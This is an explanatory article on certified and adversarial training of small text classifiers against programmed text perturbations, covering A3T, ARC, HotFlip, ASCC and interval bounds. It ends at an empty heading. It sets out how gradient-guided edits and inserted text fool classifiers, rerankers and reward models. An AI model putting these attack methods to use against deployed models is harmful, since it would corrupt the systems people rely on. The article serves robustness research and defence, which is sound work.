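# Certified training of language models against programmable text perturbations

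## What does it mean to certify a model against a set of changed texts?

Certified training fits a machine-learning model so that a computer can later prove, for many inputs, that small changes to the input don't change the model's answer. Here, the changes are to text, such as a misspelt word, a missing "the", or a synonym in place of the original word. A user specifies the allowed changes in a short program. A second program, the verifier, then computes bounds on the model's output that hold for every text those changes can produce, whereas ordinary testing covers only the variants someone tried. If the bounds are tight enough to prove that the model gives the same answer for a text and all its variants, the result is a certificate for that text.

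Researchers first trained image classifiers in this way, around 2018. For text, *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2020) proposed a small programming language for specifying the allowed changes and a training method called A3T. Two papers by the same researchers followed. *Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs* (2021) introduced a verifier called ARC, and *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (2024) adapted ARC to a small Transformer under the name ARC-Tran. The classifiers in all these experiments are much smaller than current language models, and the figures apply only to those classifiers.

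### Classifiers, embeddings and Transformers

A text classifier is a function that takes a text and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review, or one of four topics for a news item. The input is a string of tokens x₁x₂…xₙ from a finite vocabulary, where a token may be a word, a piece of a word or a single character. A lookup table maps each token to a vector of numbers called its embedding, which had between 64 and 300 coordinates in the A3T experiments. Further layers of the network turn the embeddings into one score per label, and the label with the highest score is the prediction. θ stands for all the network's adjustable numbers, called its parameters, and Fθ(x) for the label it predicts on the text x.

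The loss, L(x, y, θ), measures how badly the network does on a text x whose correct label is y. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label, so it is near zero for a confident correct answer and large for a confident wrong one. Training changes θ in many small steps, each meant to lower the average loss. Proofs are easier to state with a loss that is negative when the prediction is correct and positive when it is wrong, such as the highest score among the wrong labels minus the score of the correct one. Zhang and colleagues use this sign convention for certificates in the ARC paper.

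Several kinds of network can compute the scores from the embeddings. A recurrent network, such as an LSTM (long short-term memory network), reads the tokens from left to right and passes one state vector from each token to the next. A Transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models, combines information from many positions at once through an operation called attention. The Transformer adds to each token's embedding a vector that encodes the token's position, then computes three vectors from the sum: a query q, a key k and a value v. The state at position n is a weighted average of the values, in which vᵢ has the weight exp(qₙ·kᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(qₙ·kⱼ) over all j. In a decoder-only Transformer, the design of the GPT models, this average runs only over positions 1 to n. The state at the last position therefore depends on the whole text, and a classifier can compute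 its scores from that state alone. The ARC-Tran model of Zhang and colleagues works this way, with a single attention layer followed by two ordinary layers.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input with a small change that should not affect the model's prediction but does. The ARC paper gives an example from SST2, a collection of film review sentences labeled positive or negative. A normally trained network correctly labeled a sentence containing "an astonishing lack of passion or uniqueness" as negative, but the prediction became positive when Zhang and colleagues replaced "astonishing lack" with "astounding absence". Changing a few characters can have the same effect. In the A3T paper, the predicted category of a news item about a Kentucky company's grant to study peptides changed from science and technology to world news after "ky." became "yk.", "grant" became "granf"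 and "study" became "st8dy".

Larger models have the weakness too, though in a milder form. *perturber* (2026) describes a software catalogue of 68 programmed text perturbations in 11 families, and cites a 2026 study by Romanou and colleagues in which small changes to the input reduced the accuracy of large language models by up to 12%. A single perturbation reversed the ranking of two models in 63% of cases. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) follows typos, shuffled tokens and synonym swaps through GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 models, and warns that a small change in the output may hide a substantial shift in the model's internal states. Studies of this kind test only the perturbed texts that the researchers generated, so they cannot rule out that a model would do worse on one they did not generate.

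Certifying a model requires specifying exactly which changed texts the certificate covers. *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), describes the standard choice for images, which is to allow all inputs within some distance ε of the original, so that each pixel may become slightly lighter or darker. Text has no equally natural neighbourhood, because a word cannot be shifted by 0.01 and still be a word. Some earlier verifiers drew a ball around each word's embedding, but this can only describe replacing one word with another, not deleting a word.

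### Programming the allowed changes

Alternatively, one can describe the changes as rules. Each rule is a string transformation T, defined as a pair (match, replace). The match function takes a sequence of tokens and returns whether the rule applies to it. The replace function takes a matching sequence and returns a finite set of possible replacements. For example, a rule that deletes "to" and "the" matches either word and replaces it with the empty string. A synonym rule might match "movie" and replace it with "film" or "movies".

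A specification puts several rules together and gives each one a budget, the largest number of times it may apply to one text:

S = {(T₁, δ₁), (T₂, δ₂), …, (Tₙ, δₙ)}

The perturbation space S(x) is the set of all texts that the specification can produce from x. Zhang's doctoral thesis, *Towards Robust Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Software* (2024), restates the earlier definitions in a single notation. Under its definition, a text belongs to S(x) if it can be made by replacing some stretches of x and leaving everything else unchanged. Each replaced stretch must match one of the rules, and its replacement must be one that the rule permits. No two of these stretches may share a token, and no rule may exceed its budget. Budgets are upper limits, so making no replacements is also allowed, and x itself always belongs to S(x).

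Because rules cannot overlap, every rule applies to the original text and never to the output of another rule. The A3T paper illustrates this with the sentence "This house is nice" and two rules, each with a budget of one. One rule turns "nice" into "enjoyable" or "pleasant", and the other swaps two adjacent vowels. The sentence can keep "house" or have "huose", and it can end in any of the three adjectives, which makes six texts. None of them contains "plaesant", because the "ea" in "pleasant" was not in the original sentence.

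Now take the text "to the movie", with one deletion of "to" or "the" and one substitution of "movie" by "film" or "movies". There are three options for the deletion (none, "to", "the") and three for the last word, and any option of the one kind goes with any of the other. The perturbation space has these nine strings:

| | "movie" stays | "film" | "movies" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deletion | to the movie | to the film | to the movies |
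| Delete "to" | the movie | the film | the movies |
| Delete "the" | to movie | to film | to movies |

Raising the deletion budget to two would add a fourth row, with the one-word texts "movie", "film" and "movies".

A network Fθ is robust on a text x with label y, relative to S, if Fθ(z) = y for every z in S(x). Certifying the network on x means proving that this condition holds. If S(x) contains only nine strings, the proof is trivial, because we can run the network on each string and check that it outputs y.

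### Why listing every text fails

The same procedure works for somewhat larger spaces. In the A3T paper, Zhang and colleagues consider up to four deletions of stop words (very common words such as "the" and "of") combined with up to two synonym swaps. For a text of 56 tokens, the space has at most 68,002 members. A text would produce this number if, for example, it had eleven stop words that the rule can delete and fifteen words with one synonym each. There are 1 + 11 + 55 + 165 + 330 = 562 ways to delete up to four of the eleven, and 1 + 15 + 105 = 121 ways to replace up to two of the fifteen. Multiplying these gives 68,002. A small network can process that many short texts in reasonable time.

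Character-level rules produce many more variants, because they apply almost everywhere in a text. For a text of 300 characters, up to four deletions and a single substitution by a neighbouring key produce 20,252,321,116 strings. A machine that classified 10,000 of them per second would need more than three weeks to certify that one text. Confining the changes to the first 30 characters reduces the count, but with up to two substitutions there are still 7,499,469 variants. When a rule can apply at nearly every position, the count grows roughly like the number of positions raised to the power of the total budget.

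Word-level spaces also grow very large as budgets rise. In the ARC paper, the largest space for a single SST2 sentence reaches about 10¹⁰ strings when the specification allows five duplicated words and five synonym swaps. Zhang and colleagues enumerated the spaces there for budgets of one to three but gave up enumeration for four and five.

Training makes the problem worse. SST2 has 67,349 training texts. If each had only a thousand variants, one pass through the data would take 67 million evaluations of the network. Every training step also changes θ, and with it the loss on every variant, so the earlier results would be out of date.

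### What "arbitrary" covers

The papers describe their perturbation spaces as "arbitrary". In practice this means any finite set of local rewrites that somebody can program as match and replace functions. The A3T experiments used seven such rules, four for characters and three for words:

| Rule | What it matches | What it puts there | Tokens before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap characters | two adjacent characters | the same two, reversed | 2 → 2 |
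| Delete a character | any character | nothing | 1 → 0 |
| Insert a character | any character | the character and a keyboard neighbour | 1 → 2 |
| Substitute a character | any character | a keyboard neighbour | 1 → 1 |
| Delete a stop word | "and", "the", "a", "to" or "of" | nothing | 1 → 0 |
| Duplicate a word | any word | the word twice | 1 → 2 |
| Substitute a synonym | a word with a listed synonym | the synonym | 1 → 1 |

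The last column matters for verification because most earlier text verifiers could handle only rules that keep the number of tokens the same, in particular single-word substitutions.

Rules can also be specific to a task. For the ARC experiments, Zhang and colleagues wrote four rules based on the most frequent phrases in their training set of film reviews. The first swaps "this is", "it is" and their contractions for one another. The second does the same for phrases like "the movie", "this film" and "a film", with a separate set for plurals. The third drops "one of" from expressions such as "one of the most", and the fourth doubles a question mark or an exclamation mark. Each rule could apply once, alongside up to two ordinary synonym swaps. These rules are sensible, but they could not have been expressed as a distance between embeddings.

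These certificates don't cover free paraphrase, because no short list of local rules generates every way a competent writer might rephrase a sentence. *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (2026) tests language models on synonym replacement and paraphrase separately, and uses a trained model to write the paraphrases because they can change syntax and word choice throughout. A programmer could write a rule that matches one entire sentence and replaces it with any of five handwritten paraphrases, but the certificate would then cover only those five.

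The specification language is also poorly suited to changes that must be consistent with each other. Suppose the user wants to rename a person throughout a text. The specification selects matches independently, so a rule for the name, with a large enough budget, also allows texts in which the name changes in one sentence but not in the next. A certificate for this larger space would still be valid for the consistent texts, but it would be harder to get because the network must also be right on the inconsistent ones.

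Researchers also make different choices about budgets. In *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) certify small sequence models against synonym substitution with no budget. At the full setting, every word may change at the same time to any of up to eight neighbours. Two certificates "against synonyms" may therefore differ considerably in strength.

The method does not check whether the rules are reasonable. Robustness requires the label y for every text in S(x), so the user must judge whether every text in S(x) deserves it. Deleting an article is nearly always harmless. But the stop-word rule in one of the A3T paper's examples, applied with a budget of two, turns "They are at school" into "They school", and the paper's synonym list turned "a dream cast" into "a dreaming casting". A reader can still recognise the second as praise, though perhaps only just.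 If somebody added "not" to the list of stop words, the perturbation space of a hostile review would include favourable ones, and training would push the network towards ignoring negation. The resulting certificates would be mathematically correct, but they would guarantee that the network labels those favourable reviews as hostile.

The change must preserve the text's label, but not necessarily its full meaning. "One of the most moving films of the year" and "the most moving films of the year" make different claims but express the same sentiment, so the film-review rule is fine for sentiment analysis, though it would be a poor rule for a system that checks facts.

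A certificate for an original text x covers every text the rules can produce from x. A deployed system, however, may only see an altered text z. Certifying the network on z covers S(z), which need not contain x. For example, a specification that only allows deletions cannot restore a word that was removed from x. Certificates on a test set therefore show how often the network's prediction would have stayed the same if someone had altered those texts, but they don't establish that any particular incoming message can be trusted.

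### The training problem and its two bounds

Ordinary training looks for the parameters that minimise the expected loss on texts as they come. Robust training replaces the loss on each text with the worst-case loss, the highest loss the network has anywhere in the perturbation space:

minimise over θ: E [ max over z ∈ S(x) of L(z, y, θ) ]

Here E is the average over pairs (x, y) of a text and its label in the data. The formula came to text from image recognition, where Madry and colleagues made it standard in 2018. The inner maximum finds the variant of x with the highest loss under the current parameters. The outer minimum then adjusts the parameters so that even this variant gets a low loss. Without the inner maximum, the formula describes ordinary training.

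The outer part is standard. The inner part is hard to compute exactly because that would require evaluating every text in S(x). There are two ways to approximate it, one of which underestimates it and the other overestimates it.

A search evaluates the network on some members of S(x) and keeps the highest loss it finds. It may sample them at random or choose them with an attack such as HotFlip, which uses the network's gradients to estimate which edits will increase the loss most. The maximum over some of the texts cannot exceed the maximum over all of them, so a search gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss.

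A verifier goes the other way. It replaces S(x) with an over-approximation, a set that contains all of S(x) and usually much else besides, but has a shape simple enough to push through the network in a few steps. Interval bound propagation, for instance, keeps only a lowest and a highest possible value for each number in the network. The highest loss on the bigger set is at least as high as the highest loss on S(x), so the verifier gives an upper bound. For any network and any text, then:

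highest loss found by search ≤ worst-case loss ≤ verifier's bound

Using the loss that is negative for correct predictions, suppose the network's highest loss on the nine strings above is −0.3, on "to film", so it is right on all nine. An attack tries "the movie" and "to the film", finds losses of −1.4 and −0.9, and reports −0.9. A loose verifier returns +0.2, which is a true upper bound but doesn't rule out a positive loss, so there is no certificate. A tighter verifier returns −0.1, which proves that all nine predictions are correct. If the loss on "to film" were +0.5 instead, the attack would still report −0.9 after trying the same two strings, but any sound verifier would return at least +0.5.

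So a negative upper bound is a certificate. A common sufficient test, used by Xie and Alanwar, is that the lowest possible score of the correct label must be higher than the highest possible score of every other label. A positive upper bound is inconclusive. As Li and colleagues point out, either the network fails somewhere or the verifier is too loose to show that it does not. They call a verifier complete if its failure to certify always means that an adversarial example exists. Checking every text in the list is complete in this sense, and so are some cleverer methods for small networks, but the general problem is NP-complete, so in practice the known complete methods become far too slow as networks grow. Nearly all the verifiers that scale to larger networks are incomplete.

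Attacks have the opposite limitation. A successful attack proves that the network is not robust on that text by producing an example of the failure, but an unsuccessful attack leaves open whether the network is robust there.

Search-based training minimises the lower bound on the worst-case loss, so the loss on a text that the search never tried can stay high even when the bound is close to zero. Certified training minimises the upper bound, which the worst-case loss cannot exceed, so pushing the bound low enough forces the worst-case loss down too. However, a loose upper bound also penalises the network for its behaviour on points that correspond to no text in S(x), and perhaps to no text at all.

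### Four measures of accuracy

The experiments in this literature report up to four percentages for each network, all on the same set of test texts.

| Measure | A test text x with label y counts if |
|---|---|
| Normal accuracy | the network predicts y on x |
| Attack accuracy | the network still predicts y on everything that a particular attack tries |
| Exhaustive accuracy | the network predicts y on every member of S(x), checked by enumeration |
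| Certified accuracy | a verifier proves that the network predicts y on every member of S(x) |

Exhaustive accuracy is the measure we want, but we can compute it only when the perturbation space is small enough to list. Attack accuracy depends on the attack. The ARC experiments used HotFlip and counted a text if the network was right on the original and on the attack's five most promising variants. Certified accuracy also depends on the verifier, so a better verifier can raise it without any change to the network.

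The last three measures always come in a fixed order. Take a text that counts towards certified accuracy. The verifier is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements, so the network really does predict y on every member of S(x), and the text counts towards exhaustive accuracy as well. Next, take any text that counts towards exhaustive accuracy. The attack tries only members of S(x), and the network is right on all of those, so the text counts towards attack accuracy. Each group of texts contains the one before it, and dividing by the size of the test set gives:

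certified accuracy ≤ exhaustive accuracy ≤ attack accuracy

The argument requires that the verifier be sound and that the attack stay inside S(x). If an attack makes changes that the specification does not allow, accuracy under that attack may fall below exhaustive accuracy, and the two are no longer comparable. Normal accuracy is at the top of the order as long as the attack also checks the original text, as the ARC version does.

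Other branches of the field define "certified accuracy" a little differently. *CluCERT* (2025), which uses a randomised method to certify larger language models against word substitutions, computes a certified radius for each input and defines certified accuracy at level δ as the share of inputs whose radius is at least δ. Such randomised certificates hold only with high probability. Certified accuracy figures from CluCERT and ARC measure different things, even on the same data set.

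One row of results from the ARC paper shows how far apart these measures can be. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues trained an LSTM on SST2 without robust training and tested it against up to two stop-word deletions and up to two synonym swaps. Its normal accuracy was 84.6%, its accuracy under HotFlip was 71.9%, its exhaustive accuracy was 68.9% and its certified accuracy was 4.6%. The HotFlip result was within three points of the true robust accuracy, which is the exhaustive figure, but ARC failed to prove robustness on nearly two thirds of the test texts even though the network was robust on them.

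## Why is training on discovered attacks not enough?

Each step of search-based training searches S(x) for a text with a high loss, then updates the network to lower the loss on that text, usually together with the loss on the original. The method takes fairly little compute, works with any network whose gradients are available, and often makes the network more robust. The size of the improvement depends on how close the search gets to the worst text in S(x).

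### Random augmentation

The simplest search picks a perturbed text at random. In the A3T paper's experiments, Zhang and colleagues applied the rules one after another, drawing a random result each time, and trained on the sum of the losses on the original and final texts. Since each rule acts on the output of the one before, a sample can fall outside S(x). For example, one rule can duplicate "movie" and the next can replace the second copy with "film", giving "movie film".

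Random draws rarely include the few texts on which a network fails. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) counts 2,951 variants of one short sentence ("you 've seen them a million times .") when up to three characters may change to a keyboard neighbour. If the network fails on just one variant, and training draws one at random per pass through the data, thirty passes have about a 1% chance of drawing it. The chance of fixing the failure is somewhat higher, because training on the other variants may also fix it.

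The problem is far worse for longer texts because they can be altered in many more ways. *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* (Dong, Ji and colleagues, 2021) puts the average number of synonym combinations at 6¹⁰⁸ for a review in IMDB, a collection of long film reviews. Under an attack that evolves a population of altered texts, models trained with the paper's method, ASCC, were 46.0 points more accurate on IMDB than models trained with random augmentation. The gap was only 7.8 points on SNLI, a set of sentence pairs with much smaller perturbation spaces.

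### HotFlip

A network's gradients can point the search towards damaging edits. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, represent each character as a vector with a 1 in the entry for that character and 0 everywhere else. A backward pass gives the derivative of the loss J with respect to every entry, including the zeros. Replacing character a with character b at position i lowers one entry from 1 to 0 and raises another from 0 to 1, so to first order:

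estimated change in loss = ∂J/∂xᵢ(b) − ∂J/∂xᵢ(a)

One forward and one backward pass are therefore enough to estimate the change from every replacement at every position. Computing the exact changes would take a separate forward pass for each candidate. In one of the paper's examples, changing "mood" to "mooP" in a news item about Soweto's centenary turned a 57% prediction of "World" into a 95% prediction of "Sci/Tech".

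To find several edits, HotFlip uses a beam search. At each step, it keeps the b most promising partly edited texts, recomputes the gradients for each, and extends them by one edit. Finding r edits takes on the order of b·r forward and backward passes. HotFlip treats an insertion as a replacement at one position followed by replacements at every later position in the word, because the remaining characters all move one place to the right. It treats deletions the same way, except that the characters move to the left.

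HotFlip's estimate of the change in loss is only reliable for small steps, and swapping one token for another can be a large one. Suppose a word's embedding is the single number 0, its synonyms are at 1 and −2, and the loss at embedding e is 0.2 + 0.3e + 0.5e². The slope at 0 is 0.3, so HotFlip predicts a change of +0.3 for the first synonym and −0.6 for the second. It therefore picks the first, but the true changes are +0.8 and +1.4, so the second is the stronger attack. Beam search can also miss the strongest attack because it drops edits that look harmless alone but would do damage in combination.

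Ebrahimi and colleagues also trained a character-level news classifier on HotFlip's output. To save time they replaced the beam search with a single backward pass during training, and applied the best-looking replacements all at once. They then attacked the trained network with the full beam search:

| Training | Error on unperturbed texts | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 8.27% | 98.16% |
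| Random character changes | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| Noise added to embeddings | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| HotFlip | 7.65% | 69.32% |

HotFlip training was the best of the four on both counts, yet the attack still succeeded more than two thirds of the time. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute this mainly to the test-time attack, which used the same kind of edit as the training attack but searched more thoroughly.

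Accuracy under an attack can also overstate how much a network has gained from training. Zhang and colleagues trained character-level classifiers on SST2 for a perturbation space with one insertion and one substitution, then measured exhaustive accuracy by enumerating the whole space. HotFlip training raised accuracy under HotFlip from 51.0% to 70.4%, but raised exhaustive accuracy only from 24.4% to 33.4%. Random augmentation reached a similar exhaustive accuracy, 33.8%, with only 57.0% accuracy under HotFlip.

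### ASCC

ASCC, short for Adversarial Sparse Convex Combination, searches a continuous region instead of jumping between words. For each word, Dong and colleagues take the convex hull of the embeddings of the word and its synonyms, meaning all weighted averages of those vectors:

v̂ᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ v(sⱼ), with wᵢⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ wᵢⱼ = 1

Here sⱼ is the j-th permitted word at position i. The search adjusts the weights at all positions together, using ten steps of gradient ascent on the loss. A softmax keeps the weights positive and makes them add up to one, so the search never leaves the hull.

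Most points in the hull are blends of several words and correspond to no text. ASCC therefore subtracts a penalty proportional to the entropy of the weights, which is lowest when one word has all the weight. Without the penalty, a convolutional network on IMDB had 61.6% accuracy under PWWS, an attack that greedily replaces the most influential words. With the penalty at the strength Dong and colleagues chose, accuracy was 75.7%.

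An LSTM trained normally on IMDB had 1.0% accuracy under the genetic attack. Word-level HotFlip training raised this to 72.5%, and ASCC raised it to 79.0%. Accuracy on unmodified text fell from 88.5% to 82.5%. On BERT, a Transformer with about 110 million parameters, ASCC raised accuracy under attack from 16.4% to 70.2% but lowered accuracy on unmodified text from 92.2% to 77.5%.

These are strong results, but the loss that ASCC finds can be higher or lower than the true worst-case loss. The highest loss in the hull is at least as high as the highest loss on any real text, because the hull contains all the texts. However, gradient ascent may stop at a local peak and return less than the highest loss in the hull. ASCC also covers only substitutions, since each hull belongs to a fixed position in the text. And a network that withstands these searches may still be hard to verify. Zhang reports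 that ARC could certify almost none of the models trained with HotFlip or ASCC.

### A3T: searching some rules and bounding the others

A3T, or augmented abstract adversarial training, starts from the observation that searches and verifiers are good at different rules. A search can handle any rule but may miss the worst text. A verifier misses nothing, but Huang and colleagues' verifier, on which A3T builds, only handled substitutions. Zhang and colleagues therefore split the specification S into two parts. S_search holds the rules to explore by search, and S_abs holds the rules to cover with an over-approximation. For a text x with label y, each training step does the following:

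1. Search S_search(x) and keep the k strings with the highest loss. The experiments used k = 2.
2. For each of these strings z, build a region that contains every text in S_abs(z), and compute an upper bound on the loss over that region.
3. Take the largest of the k bounds and lower it, together with the ordinary loss on x. The weight on the bound grows during training.

Step 1 can use HotFlip, or it can enumerate S_search(x), which is far smaller than S(x) because it leaves out the rules in S_abs. Zhang and colleagues chose the split by hand, abstracting the two substitution rules (keyboard neighbours and synonyms) and searching over swaps, insertions, deletions and duplications. If no rule can be abstracted, A3T is the same as HotFlip training.

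The number from step 3 is neither a lower nor an upper bound on the worst-case loss. In the earlier example, "to the movie" could undergo one deletion and one substitution, and the worst-case loss was −0.3, on "to film". Suppose the search handles the deletion and keeps only one string, "to the movie", because its loss is higher than that of "the movie" or "to movie". The region around it covers "to the movie", "to the film" and "to the movies". If the highest loss on these three is −0.9, a tight verifier might return −0.7. This is below the true worst case because "to film" comes from "to movie", which the search discarded. A loose verifier might return +0.1, which is above the true worst case.

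A negative A3T loss proves that the network is right on the texts around the strings the search kept, but does not prove this for the rest of S(x). Enumerating S_search(x) does not fix this if A3T still keeps only the top k strings, because the best starting string before a substitution may not be the best one after it. Bounding the loss around every string in S_search(x) would give a valid upper bound, but the computation required would grow with the size of that set.

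### The abstraction and its limits

The region in step 2 generalises a construction by Huang and colleagues. It has to cover many combinations of edits without listing them. Write x for the embeddings of the whole text, joined into one long vector, and let x₁, …, xₘ be the vectors for all texts that differ from x by a single application of a single rule. The number of these grows only in proportion to the text's length. If Δ = δ₁ + … + δₙ is the total budget, A3T stretches each displacement by Δ:

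vᵢ = x + Δ·(xᵢ − x)

The region is the convex hull of x and the points vᵢ, and it contains every permitted text. Suppose a text is made by k edits, with k ≤ Δ. The edits do not overlap, so each changes its own coordinates, and the total displacement from x is the sum d₁ + … + dₖ of the single displacements. This equals (1/Δ)·Δd₁ + … + (1/Δ)·Δdₖ, a combination of stretched displacements whose weights add up to k/Δ. The remaining weight, 1 − k/Δ, goes to x, so the text is a weighted average of x and the points vᵢ and lies in the hull.

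Carrying a hull through a whole network would take too much computation, so A3T turns it into a box, with one interval per number, and passes the intervals through the remaining layers. This works best after the first layer. Suppose a text has ten tokens with embedding 0, and any two of them can change to 1. A first-layer unit that sums the ten embeddings can reach at most 2 on a real text, and evaluating it at the corners of the hull also gives a bound of 2. If A3T boxed the embeddings first, the box would allow all ten tokens to be 1 at once, and the bound would be 10.

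The hull is loose in other ways. A unit that reads only one token can reach 1 on a real text but 2 in the hull, because the construction doubles every displacement. The hull also merges the budgets for different rules. In one of the A3T paper's examples, the text is "cc". One rule replaces a letter with the previous letter of the alphabet, another replaces it with the next, and each may apply once. The hull must contain "bd" and "db", but it also contains "bb", which would need the first rule twice.

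The argument also depends on every edit leaving the number of tokens unchanged. Take "to the movie" again, delete "to", and pad the end with a blank to keep three positions:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | to | the | movie |
| Delete "to" | the | movie | blank |
| Replace "movie" | to | the | film |
| Both edits | the | film | blank |
| Original plus both displacements | the | movie | blank + film − movie |

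The proof requires the last two rows to match, but they differ because the deletion moved "movie" to position 2 while the substitution's displacement still applies to position 3. Swapping two adjacent characters fits the construction because it preserves length, but insertions, deletions and duplications change the length, so A3T has to search for them. A3T also needs a linear or convolutional first layer, so it could not be used with recurrent networks such as LSTMs.

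### Results of A3T

Zhang and colleagues tested A3T in 2020 on SST2 and on AG News, a collection of news items in four categories. All the networks were small, with one convolutional layer and one to three further layers. Budgets were two per rule, except for the character-level SST2 models, where they were one. On AG News the rules applied only to the first 30 or 35 characters of each text, which kept S(x) small enough to enumerate. Exhaustive accuracies, in percent, were:

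| Model and rules | Normal | Random | HotFlip | A3T with HotFlip | A3T with enumeration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, characters: swap, substitute | 60.1 | 68.2 | 84.9 | 86.4 | 86.8 |
| AG News, characters: delete, substitute | 62.5 | 69.4 | 82.7 | 85.7 | 86.2 |
| AG News, characters: insert, substitute | 59.0 | 69.7 | 82.6 | 85.5 | 86.5 |
| SST2, words: delete stop words, synonyms | 64.4 | 66.0 | 68.3 | 70.2 | 71.2 |
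| SST2, words: duplicate, synonyms | 47.9 | 49.7 | 56.0 | 57.7 | 62.7 |
| SST2, words: all three rules | 42.4 | 46.2 | 51.0 | 55.1 | 59.8 |
| SST2, characters: swap, substitute | 23.0 | 28.2 | 34.8 | 35.2 | 38.7 (printed as 48.7) |
| SST2, characters: delete, substitute | 25.8 | 29.3 | 38.0 | 32.9 | 44.8 |
| SST2, characters: insert, substitute | 24.4 | 33.8 | 33.4 | 44.7 | 55.2 |

The paper prints one result as 48.7, but the gain printed beside it (15.7 points) and the paper's averages both imply 38.7.

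A3T with enumeration had the highest exhaustive accuracy in every row, on average 6.7 points above HotFlip training. Much of that lead comes from the better search, since switching A3T from HotFlip to enumeration added 4.3 of those points. A3T with HotFlip was only about 2.4 points ahead of plain HotFlip training on average, and it was behind on SST2 with the character deletion and substitution rules. The experiments did not test enumeration without abstraction, so they don't show how much abstraction adds when the search is thorough.

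The gains cost little normal accuracy on AG News. On SST2 words with all three rules, normal accuracy dropped from 82.4% to 77.7%.

Zhang and colleagues also tried abstraction alone on swaps combined with substitutions, where both rules preserve length. On AG News, exhaustive accuracy was 86.9%, about the same as A3T's. On SST2 characters, normal accuracy was 58.8%, compared with 73.6% for A3T with HotFlip and about 50% for guessing. Zhang and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to the looseness of the over-approximation. They also describe the exhaustive accuracy of 47.0% as much lower than A3T's, but their table lists 35.2% for A3T with HotFlip. By these figures, abstraction alone produced a less accurate network, but more of its correct answers held across the whole perturbation space.

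Robustness to larger budgets depended on the rule. For word-level models trained with budgets of two, raising the test budget for stop words from one to four lowered the exhaustive accuracy of A3T with enumeration by only 1.1 points. The same increase for duplications lowered it by 11.4 points, and lowered the accuracy of every other method by at least 17.4 points.

### Does robustness carry over to other attacks?

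So far the training and the test used the same rules, but real attackers may use others. The evidence on whether training on one attack protects against others is mixed. In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026), a BERT spam filter trained only on an attack that inserts characters came within 2.3 points of a filter trained on the full range of attacks when both were tested on five similar attacks. The gap was 4.0 points when the attack reordered text and 19.8 points when it used homoglyphs, which are look-alike characters from other alphabets. *CHASE* (2026) reports a similar finding for language models trained on one family of adversarial prompts. In contrast, *destroR* (2025) reports that Bangla classifiers trained on one attack also resisted others better, though the study had not yet tested undefended models under the same protocol.

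*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, February 2026) reports the broadest test. It covers retrievers and rerankers, which score texts to rank search results, and reward models, which score a language model's answers. The models in the main experiments had between 110 million and 3 billion parameters. An editing attack succeeds if it moves an irrelevant passage to first place, or a rejected answer above the preferred one. The attacker may make up to 512 edits, which can turn the text into gibberish, so the success rates are not comparable with those for A3T's small budgets.

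Tamber and colleagues trained each model against one family of attacks at a time and then against a combination, and attacked every model in several ways. For the rerankers, attacks succeeded at these rates, in percent:

| Trained against | Simple edits | HotFlip | Fluent word swaps | Inserted sentence | Inserted query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.2 | 97.9 | 93.8 | 21.1 | 3.08 |
| Simple edits | 75.6 | 95.2 | 90.7 | 23.0 | 3.05 |
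| HotFlip | 85.2 | 88.3 | 91.4 | 21.8 | 2.96 |
| Inserted text | 96.2 | 100 | 95.9 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| Combination | 80.8 | 94.5 | 92.4 | 0.32 | 0.03 |

Simple edits change characters and words at random, while fluent swaps use words that a language model proposes to fit the context. A sentence insertion succeeds when adding an unrelated sentence raises the score of a relevant passage. The combination also includes training on small shifts of the embeddings.

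Protection carried over from one kind of edit to another, but hardly at all between edits and inserted text. After HotFlip training, an inserted sentence fooled the reranker as easily as before. Training on inserted text nearly eliminated that weakness, but HotFlip then needed an average of 52 edits to succeed, down from 62. Results were better for reward models, where training on inserted text cut the success rate of simple edits from 93.3% to 85.0%, and HotFlip training cut it to 73.7%.

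There is still a good case for this kind of training. The combined training raised the rerankers' average score on ordinary search tasks from 61.5 to 62.4, and language models trained with the more robust reward models produced answers that an AI judge preferred. But the measured protection depended on how thoroughly the attacker searched. When Tamber and colleagues limited the attack to a narrower beam and at most 128 edits, training on simple edits seemed to reduce the attack's success on a retriever much more than it did under the full search.

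## How does a verifier bound a Transformer's output over many inputs at once?

A verifier computes an upper bound on the worst-case loss by running the network's operations on sets of values instead of single values. For each operation, it uses a description of the possible inputs to compute a description of the possible outputs.

Word substitution is the easiest case, because no word changes its position. Most verifiers for Transformers assume this.

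### From synonyms to a box

The verifier first needs a description of the possible embeddings. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, use a box. At each position, they record the lowest and highest values of each embedding coordinate across the original word and all its permitted substitutes.

Suppose embeddings have two coordinates, with "movie" at (0.2, 0.5), "film" at (0.4, 0.1) and "movies" at (0.3, 0.6). The first coordinate lies in [0.2, 0.4] and the second in [0.1, 0.6], and these two intervals form a box that contains all three words. The box also contains points that are not the embedding of any word, such as (0.4, 0.6), which combines the first coordinate of "film" with the second coordinate of "movies".

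The box needs only two vectors per position, however many texts it covers. Jia and colleagues allowed each word up to eight substitutes, which gave the median IMDB review 10³¹ variants and the largest 10²⁷¹. Their box has no budget, so every word may change at once. Huang and colleagues, also in 2019, accounted for a budget by building the stretched hull that A3T later generalised, then also switched to intervals.

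The amount of empty space in the box depends on where the embeddings lie. Jia and colleagues therefore passed fixed 300-dimensional word vectors through a small trainable layer and drew the box around that layer's outputs. The box is valid because the layer processes each word separately, so the verifier can run it on every substitute one by one. Training can then move the outputs so that they fill their box better.

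### Interval bound propagation

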